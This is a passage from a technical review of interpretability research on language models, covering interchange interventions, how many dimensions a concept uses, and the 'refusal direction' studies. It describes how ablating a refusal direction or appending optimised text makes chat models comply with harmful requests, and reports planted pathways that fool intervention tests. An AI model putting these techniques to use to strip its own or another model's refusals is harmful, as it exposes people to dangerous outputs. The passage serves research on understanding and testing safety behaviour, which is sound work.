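The study covered about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks: subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

On the pronoun task, an altered activation's distance from natural ones was a poor warning sign that a test had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Two standard distance measures did worse than chance at picking out these successes, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, because the successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking shift in the activation change the answer, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

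Their detector looks at later layers instead, repeating the intervention while holding each MLP neuron there within the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer. If much of the model's preference for that answer disappears, the answer depended on unusual activity. The detector's AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A variant that checks combinations did better in some models and no better than chance in others.

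The results for DAS are more worrying. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with the more visible kinds of pathway, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly from the pathways. On subject–verb agreement, the share ranged from under 10% in GPT-2 to 47–76% in Qwen.

They also stopped DAS from using the directions that carried most of the genuine signal. It still succeeded on 8–26% of examples in the pronoun task, mostly through the planted pathways. In GPT-2, nearly all of unrestricted DAS's successes on this task came through those pathways. Penalising unusual activity in later layers cut that share to under 5%, but it didn't fix the restricted version.

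The planted pathways were strong and easy to find, so these figures show how an optimiser behaves when a shortcut exists, but not how common shortcuts are. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. The main exception was restricted DAS in Qwen, where 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement relied heavily on such neurons in one setting.

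The low rate fits the view that hidden pathways are rare in practice. But the same check detected at most 2.6% of wrong-mechanism successes when the planted neurons stayed within their ranges, so it can't rule out hidden pathways that stay within those ranges.

### When part of an activation does more than the whole

In the GPT-2 experiment, even the residual-stream direction that passed the tests had a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% versus 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this can happen and attribute most of it to how DAS learns.

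Let Δ be h_source − h_base, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. For small changes, exchanging along a unit direction d changes the output by (w · d)(d · Δ), and exchanging the whole activation changes it by w · Δ. If a set of perpendicular directions spans the space, their separate effects add up to the effect of exchanging the whole activation.

In the toy network, exchanging values along (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and the third coordinate changes the output by +4, −4 and +4, for a total of +4. Exchanging only part of the activation can therefore change the output more than exchanging all of it, if exchanging the rest would change the output in the opposite direction.

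The single direction with the largest effect lies halfway between w and Δ. If θ is the angle between them, its effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of exchanging the whole activation. In the toy network, θ is about 72 degrees, so the effect is 2.08 times as large. Exchanging from x = 5 into x = 1 along this direction produces an output of about 9.3 instead of 5. DAS usually trains with a loss that keeps falling as the probability of the source's answer rises, so it tends to overshoot in this way.

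Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in 14 models, from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They started with the last activation before the output, where exchanging the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the prompt. With the usual loss, the median effect of DAS was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large as this true effect, depending on the model. When they changed only the loss, to one that penalises any difference from the true effect, the median was within 3.0% of it.

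Other differences between the source and base might have explained the excess. If those differences push the output the other way, exchanging only a direction that isolates the concept should have a larger effect than exchanging the whole activation. For example, some of the test pairs changed the noun as well as its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that changed only the number, and DAS still overshot by about as much.

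In the middle layers of six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than exchanging the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS had a significant positive effect but exchanging the whole activation did not, as in the MLP case. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the prompt.

Much of the excess disappeared when the experimenters held attention at its normal pattern, so the learned directions worked partly by drawing more attention to the altered position. Exchanging values along the difference of means, which isn't trained on the output, generally had an effect close to that of exchanging the whole activation.

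Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting a learned direction's effect alongside the effect of exchanging the whole activation at the same location, and attributing any excess to the training objective. If exchanging the whole activation has no effect, the learned direction's effect is not evidence that the model uses that location. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods by the size of their effects, DAS scores two to three times as high as exchanging the whole activation. By this standard, DAS's higher score doesn't show that it finds concepts more accurately.

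The comparison measures only the size of an effect. The misleading direction in the toy network has exactly the same effect as the whole activation, so it would pass.

### Why the map has to be restricted

DAS exchanges values along straight directions, but a model might store a concept in a more complicated way. A seemingly natural extension is to transform the activation with any learned invertible function φ, exchange some of the transformed coordinates, and then apply the inverse of φ to recover an ordinary activation.

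*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that this test is uninformative if φ can be any function. For any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task, some φ makes every exchange come out as the algorithm predicts, under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations, that some activation at each layer can produce each output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

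Roughly, φ can act as a lookup table. Since every prompt has its own activation, φ can map each one to whatever coordinates the algorithm requires. An exchange creates a combination of coordinates that may belong to no prompt, so the inverse of φ can map it to any unused activation that gives the desired answer. The test can then succeed almost regardless of the network's usual computation.

A flexible φ can also learn such a match in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing a sentence with the right name. The two smallest never learned the task. With a flexible non-linear φ, exchanges still matched the algorithm on all test sentences in models with random weights, which can't have learned any algorithm.

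In the largest model, an eight-layer φ gave nearly perfect results throughout training, even though the model only began to master the task around step 3,000. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

The assumption of linearity therefore matters in these tests, because a single direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 numbers to adjust, far too few to store a separate answer for every prompt. But the assumption also makes a failed exchange ambiguous, since the model may use the concept but store it non-linearly.

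Allowing nonlinear maps brings back the problem that control tasks were meant to solve for probes, which is that the map may learn the task itself. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Using only linear maps doesn't guarantee a sound result either. Their linear maps sometimes gave the algorithm's answer more often than the model itself got the task right, which suggests that even a linear map can learn some of the task.

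Testing on new material helps to expose a lookup table. The flexible φ did badly when the names in the test sentences were absent from the training sentences. For a refusal direction found by optimisation, the equivalent test is to exchange values between requests whose topics and wording were not in its training data.

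## How to count the dimensions of a concept

When a paper calls a concept one-dimensional, it usually means that a single direction passed one test. One direction may be enough to detect the concept, to remove the information that linear probes can read, or to produce the behaviour when added to the activations. Stopping the behaviour by ablation may take more directions, and so may transferring the effect between prompts by swapping their activations along those directions. Some papers instead count the directions that account for most of the variation in the activations. These counts can differ even for the same model and prompts because they measure different things.

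### Why one direction erases a two-valued concept

For a yes-or-no concept, ablating one direction, the difference between the two groups' means, is always enough to defeat linear probes. Both groups then have the same mean, so any linear probe gives them the same average score.

The usual training losses are convex, so the average loss over a set of scores is at least the loss at their average. The probe's loss on each group is therefore at least what it would be if every activation got the average score s. A probe that gives every activation the same score is making a constant guess, so no choice of w and b can beat the best constant guess.

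A concept with k values has k mean activations, one for each value. Subtracting one mean from each of the others gives k − 1 vectors, and ablating the subspace they span makes all the means equal. That subspace has at most k − 1 dimensions, but it can have fewer. For example, if three levels of severity have means at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the means lie on a line, so ablating one direction is enough.

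The proof depends only on the labels and the means, not on what later layers do with the activation. Erasing a two-valued concept with one direction would work just as well if the model used a hundred directions to act on the concept, so successful erasure can't show that the mechanism has one dimension.

### A model with two routes to refusal

Suppose each of a model's activations consists of two numbers. The first is high for requests about weapons, and the second for requests about fraud. The model refuses if either number exceeds 0.5. Half of the harmful test prompts have the activation (2, 0) and half have (0, 2). Every harmless prompt has (0, 0).

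The harmful mean is (1, 1), so the difference-in-means direction is (1, 1)/√2. Every harmful prompt has the value 1.41 along it and every harmless prompt has the value 0, so a probe separates them perfectly. Adding (1, 1) to a harmless activation gives (1, 1), and the model refuses. The added vector is no larger than the normal gap between the groups, so the refusal can't be dismissed as an effect of steering too strongly.

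Ablating the direction turns (2, 0) into (1, −1). The first number is still above 0.5, so the model still refuses. Likewise, (0, 2) becomes (−1, 1), which also leads to refusal. The model answers every prompt exactly as before, even though both groups now have the mean (0, 0) and a newly trained linear probe would learn nothing. (The theorem is about training loss. A hand-written rule that flags activations whose first number exceeds 0.5 would still catch half of the harmful prompts.)

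Ablating any other single direction would not stop all the refusals. Suppose we ablate the unit vector (a, b). The first number for weapons requests becomes 2 − 2a² = 2b², and the second number for fraud requests becomes 2a². These add up to 2, so at least one is 1 or more, and the model still refuses that kind of request.

The result of an exchange depends on which prompt supplies the value. Giving a harmless prompt the value from a harmful one produces (1, 1), and the model refuses every time, so by this measure one direction accounts for the whole effect. Giving a harmful prompt the harmless value does the same as ablation here, so it never stops a refusal.

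Counting by variance is different again. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the variance is 1.0 along (1, −1)/√2, which separates weapons from fraud, and 0.5 along (1, 1)/√2. The activations therefore vary most along a direction on which harmful and harmless prompts have the same average.

| What the directions have to do | Directions needed |
|---|---|
| Separate harmful from harmless prompts | 1 |
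| Erase what a linear probe can learn | 1 |
| Cause refusal when added | 1 |
| Cause refusal by exchange into a harmless prompt | 1 |
| Stop all refusals by exchange into a harmful prompt | 2 |
| Stop all refusals by ablation | 2 |
| Explain 90% of the variance | 2 |

Ablation can also give too low a count. If the model refused only when both numbers exceeded 0.5, and all harmful prompts had the activation (2, 2), then ablating either number would stop every refusal. One direction would pass the test, although the model needs both numbers to refuse. Anyone reporting a concept's dimension should therefore state which test and prompts produced it.

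Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness directions in Qwen2 that differed considerably between categories, so different kinds of harm could plausibly have separate routes.

### Counting the dimensions of correctness

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied several of these tests to the concept of whether an answer is correct. They gave 11 models (124 million to 14 billion parameters) correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions and recorded the activation at the last token. Linear probes distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97.

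To count the dimensions useful for detection, Cho and colleagues trained probes on only the directions that covary most with the label. Every model did best with between 2 and 8 directions. In the smallest GPT-2, the AUROC was 0.72 with one direction, 0.76 with three and 0.62 with 32. They attribute the fall to the extra directions carrying mostly noise, which a probe trained on a limited number of labels can't filter out. The best number therefore depends partly on how much labeled data the researcher has.

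The first direction alone also performed almost as well as the best number of directions, which raised the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.07. In nine of the 11 models, a probe on the whole activation raised it further by about the same amount, so the small subspace probably didn't contain everything the model encoded about correctness.

For the steering test, the study fitted a direction on 200 questions and added it while six models answered the other 617. In Qwen2-7B, the error rate was 61% with the strongest push towards incorrect answers and 52% with the strongest push the other way, a difference of 9.1 percentage points. A random direction changed the error rate by less than one point. Across the six models, the difference ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. The weakest result, for Gemma-2-2B, is unconvincing because the two control directions changed the error rate by 3.1 and 4.5 points the opposite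 way. The study scored answers by counting the words they shared with reference answers, which is a rough measure of correctness.

In the erasure test, removing one direction reduced the probe's AUROC from 0.77–0.94 to about 0.5 in all five models tested. The theorem guarantees that some direction can do this, so Cho and colleagues don't treat the result as evidence about the number of dimensions. When they used iterative nullspace projection instead, the AUROC was still 0.58 to 0.75 after 32 rounds. This method needs more than 32 directions to erase a concept that the first method erases with one, because a trained probe's direction can differ from the difference of means. Neither test measured whether the model's own answers changed.

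Cho and colleagues argue that only distributed alignment search (DAS) puts an upper limit on the number of dimensions. They trained it to find subspaces of 1 to 32 dimensions in which swapping values between a correct and an incorrect answer would flip a prediction. Performance peaked at one to five dimensions in the five models tested, so they conclude that the causal effect fits in at most five dimensions.

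That bound is weaker than it sounds. The prediction that had to flip came from a classifier applied to stored activations, and the rest of the language model never ran. The experiment therefore measures how many dimensions a classifier needs, which may differ from how many the model uses to produce an answer. In every model, the AUROC with one dimension was also within about 0.01 of the best, so the results can't reliably distinguish one dimension from five.

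Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS also tends to exaggerate effects. This can make a small subspace look sufficient when the model normally uses a larger one.

Cho and colleagues also checked whether the correct or incorrect answers formed several clusters, as the harmful prompts do in the two-route model. In Qwen2-7B, a classifier that used the distance to each group's mean had an AUROC of 0.913. The AUROC fell to 0.886 with two centres per group and 0.897 with three. They take this as evidence that each group is a single cluster. But they had already reduced the activations to the eight directions most related to the label. In the two-route model, that reduction would discard the direction (1, −1), because it has no covariance with the label, and the two clusters would merge. The check could therefore miss the kind of structure that makes ablation fail.

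The dimensions also depend on the dataset. A probe trained on HaluEval, another collection of correct and incorrect answers, reached an AUROC of 0.99 on it, but its direction had an absolute cosine similarity of only 0.08 with the TruthfulQA direction. Correctness could therefore look one-dimensional in each dataset and still take several dimensions across all of them. The datasets do share some structure, though. In the five instruction-tuned models tested, probes trained on TruthfulQA alone had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, and training on several datasets at once raised this average to 0.73 to 0.91.

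Most of these results also come from answers the researchers supplied. On multiple-choice questions, a detector for Qwen2-7B had an AUROC of 0.957 on supplied answers but 0.688 on answers the model chose.

### Concepts with many values

A yes-or-no label gives only two means, and two points always lie on a line, so it can't reveal a more complicated shape. The days of the week give seven means, which lie on a circle in some models. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the days are evenly spaced, then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). They have the same first coordinate, so the second is needed to distinguish them.

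A tilted direction could give all seven days different values, but adding a fixed vector would not turn every day into the next, because the steps between days differ. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), and the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87). Rotating the circle by a seventh of a turn does turn every day into the next, and a rotation requires two dimensions. Erasing the days also requires removing two directions, fewer than the general limit of six for seven values.

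Fitting a circle to the activations shows only how the means are arranged. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger test by Engels and colleagues, who replaced the angle for one day with the angle for another and rebuilt the activation. This changed the model's predictions about days, which is evidence that later computation responds to the position on the circle.

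Appapogu and colleagues built their benchmark for concepts such as animals and countries, which have many values and no obvious order. They start with sentences that stop just before the concept word, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is". Each method uses the activations at that point to model the concept as a line, a flat subspace or some other shape. The researchers then draw random points from the shape and pull the model's activations towards them while it answers unrelated prompts. If the shape captures the concept of animals, the model should mention an animal in every answer, and many different animals across answers. A judge model rates the answers, and the ratings give a score from 0 to 2.

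In Gemma-3-1B, the two methods that use a single direction scored 0.68 and 1.04, while flat subspaces fitted to the concept scored 1.54 to 1.59. The subspace scores hardly changed between 1 and 16 dimensions, so the extra dimensions can't explain most of the gain. The gain is therefore not strong evidence that such concepts need several dimensions.

The position of the subspace explains more of the result. A single direction gives a line through the origin, where every activation value is zero, while the flat subspaces passed through the mean activation of the concept's examples. Random points scattered in all directions around that mean scored 1.39. In the other three models, the scattered points did substantially worse, so the choice of directions also mattered in those models. Appapogu and colleagues have good evidence that a concept needs a location as well as a direction, but much less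 evidence about how many dimensions it has.

For days of the week, they also fitted a closed curve through the seven means. The curve scored higher than the best flat subspace in Gemma-3-27B (1.93 vs. 1.84), lower in Llama-3.1-8B (1.71 vs. 1.81), and about the same in Qwen-3.5-4B. But the curve had an advantage because it used all seven days, while the other methods used a subset. When the researchers withheld some days from the curve too, its lead in Gemma disappeared. Since a flat plane can contain the whole circle, these scores are weak evidence that the models use a curve.

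### Cylinders and curves in steering

Steering with one vector often works on some prompts and fails on others. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, offer a geometric explanation that still treats concepts as straight directions. A d-dimensional space can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap, and steering along one also affects others.

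For each prompt, Gao and colleagues measure how the activation changes when the prompt also asks for the concept, and they use that change as the axis of a cylinder. A steering vector averaged over many prompts rarely points exactly along a particular prompt's axis, so part of it is perpendicular to the axis. In their account, that part helps or hinders the concept depending on which way it points around the cylinder.

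In Gemma-2B, gradually shrinking the part of the steering vector at right angles made the concept appear only at higher doses, but the text also stayed coherent at higher doses, so this part affects the output. Pairs of prompts with similar axes didn't tend to respond at similar doses of the same steering vector (the correlation was −0.03).

The cylinder is partly a product of the analysis. To map it, Gao and colleagues optimised steering vectors of up to 20 different lengths for one prompt and found the three perpendicular lines along which these vectors varied most. They used the first as the axis and the other two as the plane around it. This procedure would give an axis and a plane for almost any set of vectors. Within the plane, some directions promoted the concept and opposite ones tended to suppress it, but any smooth response to small pushes has this property, because reversing a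 small push reverses its effect.

The experiments by Gao and colleagues better support the more modest claim that the best vector to add differs between prompts. One direction may then be enough to steer a given prompt, although steering a whole dataset reliably takes many directions.

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, argue that an intervention should move the activation along a curved path. Their method in effect adds products of the activation's entries, such as h₁² and h₁h₂, as extra coordinates and keeps the main directions of variation. It moves the activation along the difference of means in this new space, then converts the result back into an ordinary activation. A straight move in the new space becomes a curved one in the original space, with a direction and length that depend on the starting point.

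Such products can capture information that linear erasure leaves behind. After ablation in the two-route model, h₁² is 1 for every harmful prompt and 0 for every harmless one, so adding h₁² to a linear probe's inputs lets it separate the groups perfectly again.

On multiple-choice questions about traits such as power-seeking, curved steering had a larger effect than straight steering in seven of eight comparisons across two small models. In Llama-3.2-1B, curved steering raised the probability of the power-seeking option by up to 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering. On open-ended answers, which a judge model scored for traits such as humour and rudeness, curved steering did better in only three of eight comparisons and tied in one.

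Even if curved steering clearly outperformed straight steering, the result could have several explanations. The curved method is more flexible and includes straight steering as a special case. The two methods can also move an activation by different distances at the same nominal strength. In Phi-3.5-mini, straight steering changed the multiple-choice answers by less than 3 points for every trait, which may mean only that the steering was too weak.

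Raval and colleagues also tried to measure curvature directly. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress activations into a few coordinates and then reconstruct them. For pairs of activations, they divided the length of the shortest path through the learned space by the straight-line distance, and they interpret ratios far from 1 as evidence against a flat geometry. But they define the path length in the units of the original activations and the straight-line distance in the compressed coordinates. Doubling the scale of those coordinates would halve the ratio without changing the curvature, so the ratio alone can't establish curvature.

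Their most informative result comes from dividing Llama's activations for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, into clusters. The best straight direction for each cluster differed substantially from the overall one. A curved representation would produce this pattern, but so would several straight directions that each apply to a different kind of prompt, like the two routes to refusal. Better steering is consistent with both explanations. Swapping a curved coordinate between prompts would be a stronger test, as long as the prompts differ from those used to fit the curve, because a flexible enough map can learn the expected answers by itself.

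## Refusal and the claim that one direction controls it

The best-known claim that one direction controls a safety behaviour comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. In each model, removing a single direction reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. Later studies found many other directions with the same two effects, as well as kinds of refusal that one direction fails to control.

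### One direction in 13 chat models

Arditi and colleagues started with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At every layer and every template token between the instruction and the reply, they subtracted the mean activation for the harmless instructions from the mean for the harmful ones. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate vectors.

To choose among the candidates, they tested adding and ablating each one on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They measured refusal by the log-odds that the reply would open with a typical refusal token, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They chose the candidate whose ablation lowered this score the most on harmful instructions, provided it met three conditions. Adding the vector had to bring the average score on harmless instructions above zero. Ablating it had to leave next-token predictions on harmless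 instructions almost unchanged. The vector also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because one from the last few layers might only stop the model from writing the word "I".

They then tested the chosen direction on 100 new harmful and 100 new harmless instructions. They intervened at every token position, ablating the direction at every layer but adding it, at its full length, at only one. They graded the replies to harmful instructions by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and by asking a second model whether each reply was safe. Neither measure is enough alone, since a reply can apologise and then give harmful information, or contain neither a refusal nor anything harmful.

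In Llama-3 8B, ablating the direction cut the share of replies with a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share judged safe from 97% to 15%. Adding the vector made models refuse ordinary requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal. The two tests support the claims that refusal depends on the direction and that the direction can produce it. The added vector is as long as the distance between the group means, so the result doesn't rely on an extremely large shift. However, they computed the vector at one token position and added it at every position, and a shift of that size may be unusual at the others.

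A smaller experiment comes closer to testing mediation because it changes the input instead of editing the activations directly. In the smallest Qwen model, adding a particular string of text after a harmful request stopped refusals. The string also lowered the activations' alignment with the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length did not. We would expect this result if the direction mediates refusal, but the string may also have changed other things that affect refusal. The experiment covers only one string and one model.

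### Selection, side effects and meaning

Arditi and colleagues chose their direction from many differences of means, partly for its causal effects. They then tested it on separate instructions, so its success there is evidence that it controls refusal. But that success doesn't extend to a difference of means from an arbitrary layer and token. In the forum post described earlier, for example, ablating a difference-of-means direction in Gemma-2 slightly raised the refusal rate.

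The conditions also allowed large differences between models. In Gemma 7B, adding the chosen vector brought the average log-odds of refusal on the validation instructions to 6.85, which corresponds to a probability of 99.9%. In Llama-3 70B the average was 0.13, or 53%, so its vector barely met the condition for producing refusal.

Removing the direction had little effect on most standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Scores fell by less than one percentage point on average, and the clearest exception was Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points in mathematics. But accuracy on TruthfulQA fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues note that TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, where a model that readily refuses may also be quick to correct false premises.

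Subtracting the vector from Llama-3 8B's activations stopped refusals as well as ablation did, but it did more damage to harmless text. Average prediction loss on the model's own replies to harmless instructions rose from 0.195 to 0.441 with subtraction and to 0.213 with ablation. This is probably because harmless activations already have low values along the direction, so subtracting a fixed amount pushes them well below their usual range, while ablation moves them much less.

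Ablating the direction affects the model's decision to refuse rather than its ability to write refusal phrases. Arditi and colleagues checked this by asking the ablated Llama-3 8B to repeat a refusal sentence, and it did so word for word.

It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Their training data can't distinguish these possibilities, because they kept only harmful instructions that the model was likely to refuse and harmless ones that it was likely to answer. They also call their result an existence proof, meaning that they show such a direction exists but don't claim to have found the best one.

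One of their own findings supports the view that the direction encodes harm. Developers make a chat model by further training a base model, which mostly just continues text. Arditi and colleagues took the refusal directions from four chat models and measured them in the corresponding base models. Harmful instructions aligned with the direction and harmless ones did not, much as in the chat models. The base models therefore already distinguished harmful from harmless instructions, and chat training may have taught them to refuse using that signal.

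### Cones of refusal directions

A direction that controls refusal need not be the only one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) defined a refusal direction by two properties and searched for directions with both. The first is monotonic scaling, which means that adding more of the direction should steadily raise the probability of refusal. The second is surgical ablation, which means that removing the direction should make the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, without changing its behaviour on harmless ones.

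They found such directions by optimisation in seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. An optimised direction stopped refusals about as well as the difference of means but had smaller side effects. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the difference of means lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7. So some of the loss Arditi and colleagues observed probably comes from parts of the difference of means that aren't necessary for refusal.

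For their main result, Wollschläger and colleagues looked for concept cones in which every direction has the two properties. A concept cone contains all the combinations of several perpendicular directions in amounts of zero or more. With two directions b₁ and b₂, the cone contains b₁ + b₂ and b₁ + 3b₂, but not b₁ − b₂, because subtracting b₂ would work against refusal. A subspace would contain all three.

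They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models. To test each cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and ablated them one at a time. Ablating the least effective samples worked less well as the number of dimensions grew, and substantially less well at five dimensions in Gemma 2 2B. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported larger cones, perhaps because their activations have more entries (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest). Most directions in the larger Qwen cones could still cause refusal when added, even where ablating them no longer worked well.

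Different directions also tended to work on different prompts. For Gemma 2 2B, choosing the best of a few directions for each prompt stopped more refusals than ablating one direction and choosing the best of a few sampled replies. The difference disappeared with many attempts.

It is tempting to conclude that a five-dimensional cone reflects five things the model uses to refuse, but a simple example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the model refuses when the first exceeds 0.5. Harmful requests have the activation (1, 1) and harmless ones (0, 0). The second number accompanies harm, but the model never uses it. If we ablate a direction at an angle φ to the first axis, the first number of a harmful activation becomes

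1 − cos φ (cos φ + sin φ).

| Angle φ | Direction | First number after ablation | Dose above which a harmless request is refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| −22.5° | (0.92, −0.38) | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| 0° | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 45° | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0.71 |
| 67.5° | (0.38, 0.92) | 0.5 | 1.31 |
| 90° | (0, 1) | 1 | None |

Ablating any direction from −22.5 to 67.5 degrees stops refusals without changing any harmless activation, and adding it causes refusals. The two extreme directions are at right angles, so they define a two-dimensional cone with both required properties, even though refusal in this model depends on a single number.

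As with harm and chemistry in the earlier example, the extra directions work only because the second number always accompanies the first. Cones in real models may reflect several mechanisms, but finding a cone does not by itself show that there are several.

### Why orthogonal directions can still interact

The basis directions of a cone are at right angles, or orthogonal, so removing one doesn't change the value along another at the same layer. But it can change that value at later layers. Suppose an activation is (3, 1) and the next layer adds twice the first number to the second, which gives (3, 7). If we remove the first direction before that layer, the activation becomes (0, 1), and the layer leaves it unchanged. The value along the second direction is now 1 instead of 7.

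Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction. They found a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-of-means direction, and ablating either one reduced the activations' alignment with the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent over a set of layers if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer in the set. This condition accounts for the effects of intermediate layers, including nonlinear effects.

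They then searched for refusal directions that were nearly independent of the difference of means and of each other. Ablating any of these directions stopped far more refusals than ablating a random one. Each additional direction tended to be weaker than the last, either because the model has only a few of them or because each new direction must meet more conditions, which makes the search harder. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of them together had a larger effect than ablating one, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the difference of means. Combining differences of means from several layers did not produce a similar gain.

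Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. Their evidence, that some directions are independent of each other, is better than the evidence from cones, but it doesn't rule out a shared cause of refusal later in the model. In the two-number example, the extreme directions are orthogonal, and if no later layer mixes the two numbers, ablating one direction leaves the value along the other unchanged. (The definition of independence compares cosines instead of values, but these nearly agree when an activation has thousands of entries.) Yet both directions stop refusals by lowering the first number.

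The gain from ablating several directions together has the same ambiguity. It could come from removing separate mechanisms, or from removing more of a single mechanism, since each independent direction was weaker than the difference of means. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that they optimised all the directions towards the same set of target replies, which may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

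### Does an optimised direction use a normal pathway?

The exchange experiments on GPT-2 showed that optimisation can find a direction that changes the output through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary use. A direction found by searching for an effect on refusal could also work through such a pathway.

Wollschläger and colleagues tested part of this objection by checking whether any input could change the value along one of their independent directions. They searched for text that would lower the activations' alignment with the direction when added to a harmful request, and they found some. With that text added, the model complied with 36% of harmful requests, about as often as when they ablated the direction.

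This evidence is inconclusive because a misleading direction can also respond to inputs, as the one in the earlier three-number network did. The search for text also rewarded compliance directly, so the text may have caused compliance through something other than the direction. Even if unusual text can affect a direction, that direction may play no part in the model's response to ordinary requests.

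Results on other data offer some reassurance about single optimised directions. A direction that works only because of an accidental correlation in the training prompts should do badly on harmful requests from other sources. On two other collections of requests, optimised directions performed about as well as the difference of means, which is less likely to use a dormant pathway because it wasn't optimised for its effect. These results give weaker support to the cones and independent directions, which are harder to find and have weaker effects.

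A more direct test would swap the values along each direction between matched harmful and harmless requests, then compare the effect with that of swapping the whole activation. Arditi et al. and Wollschläger et al. relied mainly on addition and ablation, so their experiments can't show how much of a harmful request's normal effect passes through any one direction.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

The studies so far treat refusal as a response to harmful requests, but models also decline for other reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of requests. Six involved safety, content policy or professional advice, such as requests for hate speech or help with a crime. Two had requests that exceeded the model's abilities or treated it as a person, and two had requests that were incomplete or impossible to answer definitely.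 The last set came from a test of over-refusal, which is when models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Each set's direction was a difference of means computed from 32 requests that called for a refusal and 32 harmless ones, in the Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B chat models. In Gemma, the directions for different sets typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to orthogonal. Directions recomputed from new samples of the same kind of request had average similarities of at least 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain the lower similarities between sets. The safety sets formed one cluster, and the sets about missing information or ability formed another.

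Two refusal directions can have a cosine of 0.5 because they share a harmless baseline, so the cosine alone doesn't establish a shared refusal signal. Ten of the 11 directions were computed using the same pool of harmless prompts. If the means for two kinds of refused request are as far from each other as each is from the harmless mean, the three means form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5. Testing whether the model uses what the directions have in common requires an intervention.

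Joad and colleagues first added each direction while the models responded to 200 prompts. Half of the prompts called for a refusal and half did not, and in each half the unmodified model refused 50 and answered 50. With any of the 11 directions added, Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts in each half. The results in Llama and Qwen were similar, except for the direction from incomplete requests. With that direction added, Llama refused 65% and 70% of the two halves, and Qwen's refusal rates stayed close to the original 50%.

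They interpret the directions as a single control knob, and a simple model explains why such different directions would behave alike. Suppose the language model refuses when the activation's value along some axis exceeds a threshold. Adding the same vector to every activation raises that value equally for every request, so the requests stay in the same order and steering has the same effect as lowering the threshold. A vector at a wider angle to the axis must be scaled up more, but it produces the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests.

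However, the reported doses are a poor test of this account, because any two directions look the same when a model refuses nearly everything. Joad and colleagues also tested lower doses and describe broadly the same trade-off, although the directions for requests unrelated to safety approached total refusal more gradually.

The choice of direction did affect the wording of refusals. The researchers added each direction to 25 harmful prompts that the model already refused and used a language model to classify the stated reasons for refusal. In Gemma, the direction from requests that treat the model as a person made the model's limitations a stated reason in every refusal. The direction from incomplete requests made an unclear request a stated reason in 76% of refusals. The effect was weaker in Llama, where safety was still the most common reason with the first direction.

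### What ablation and SAE features add

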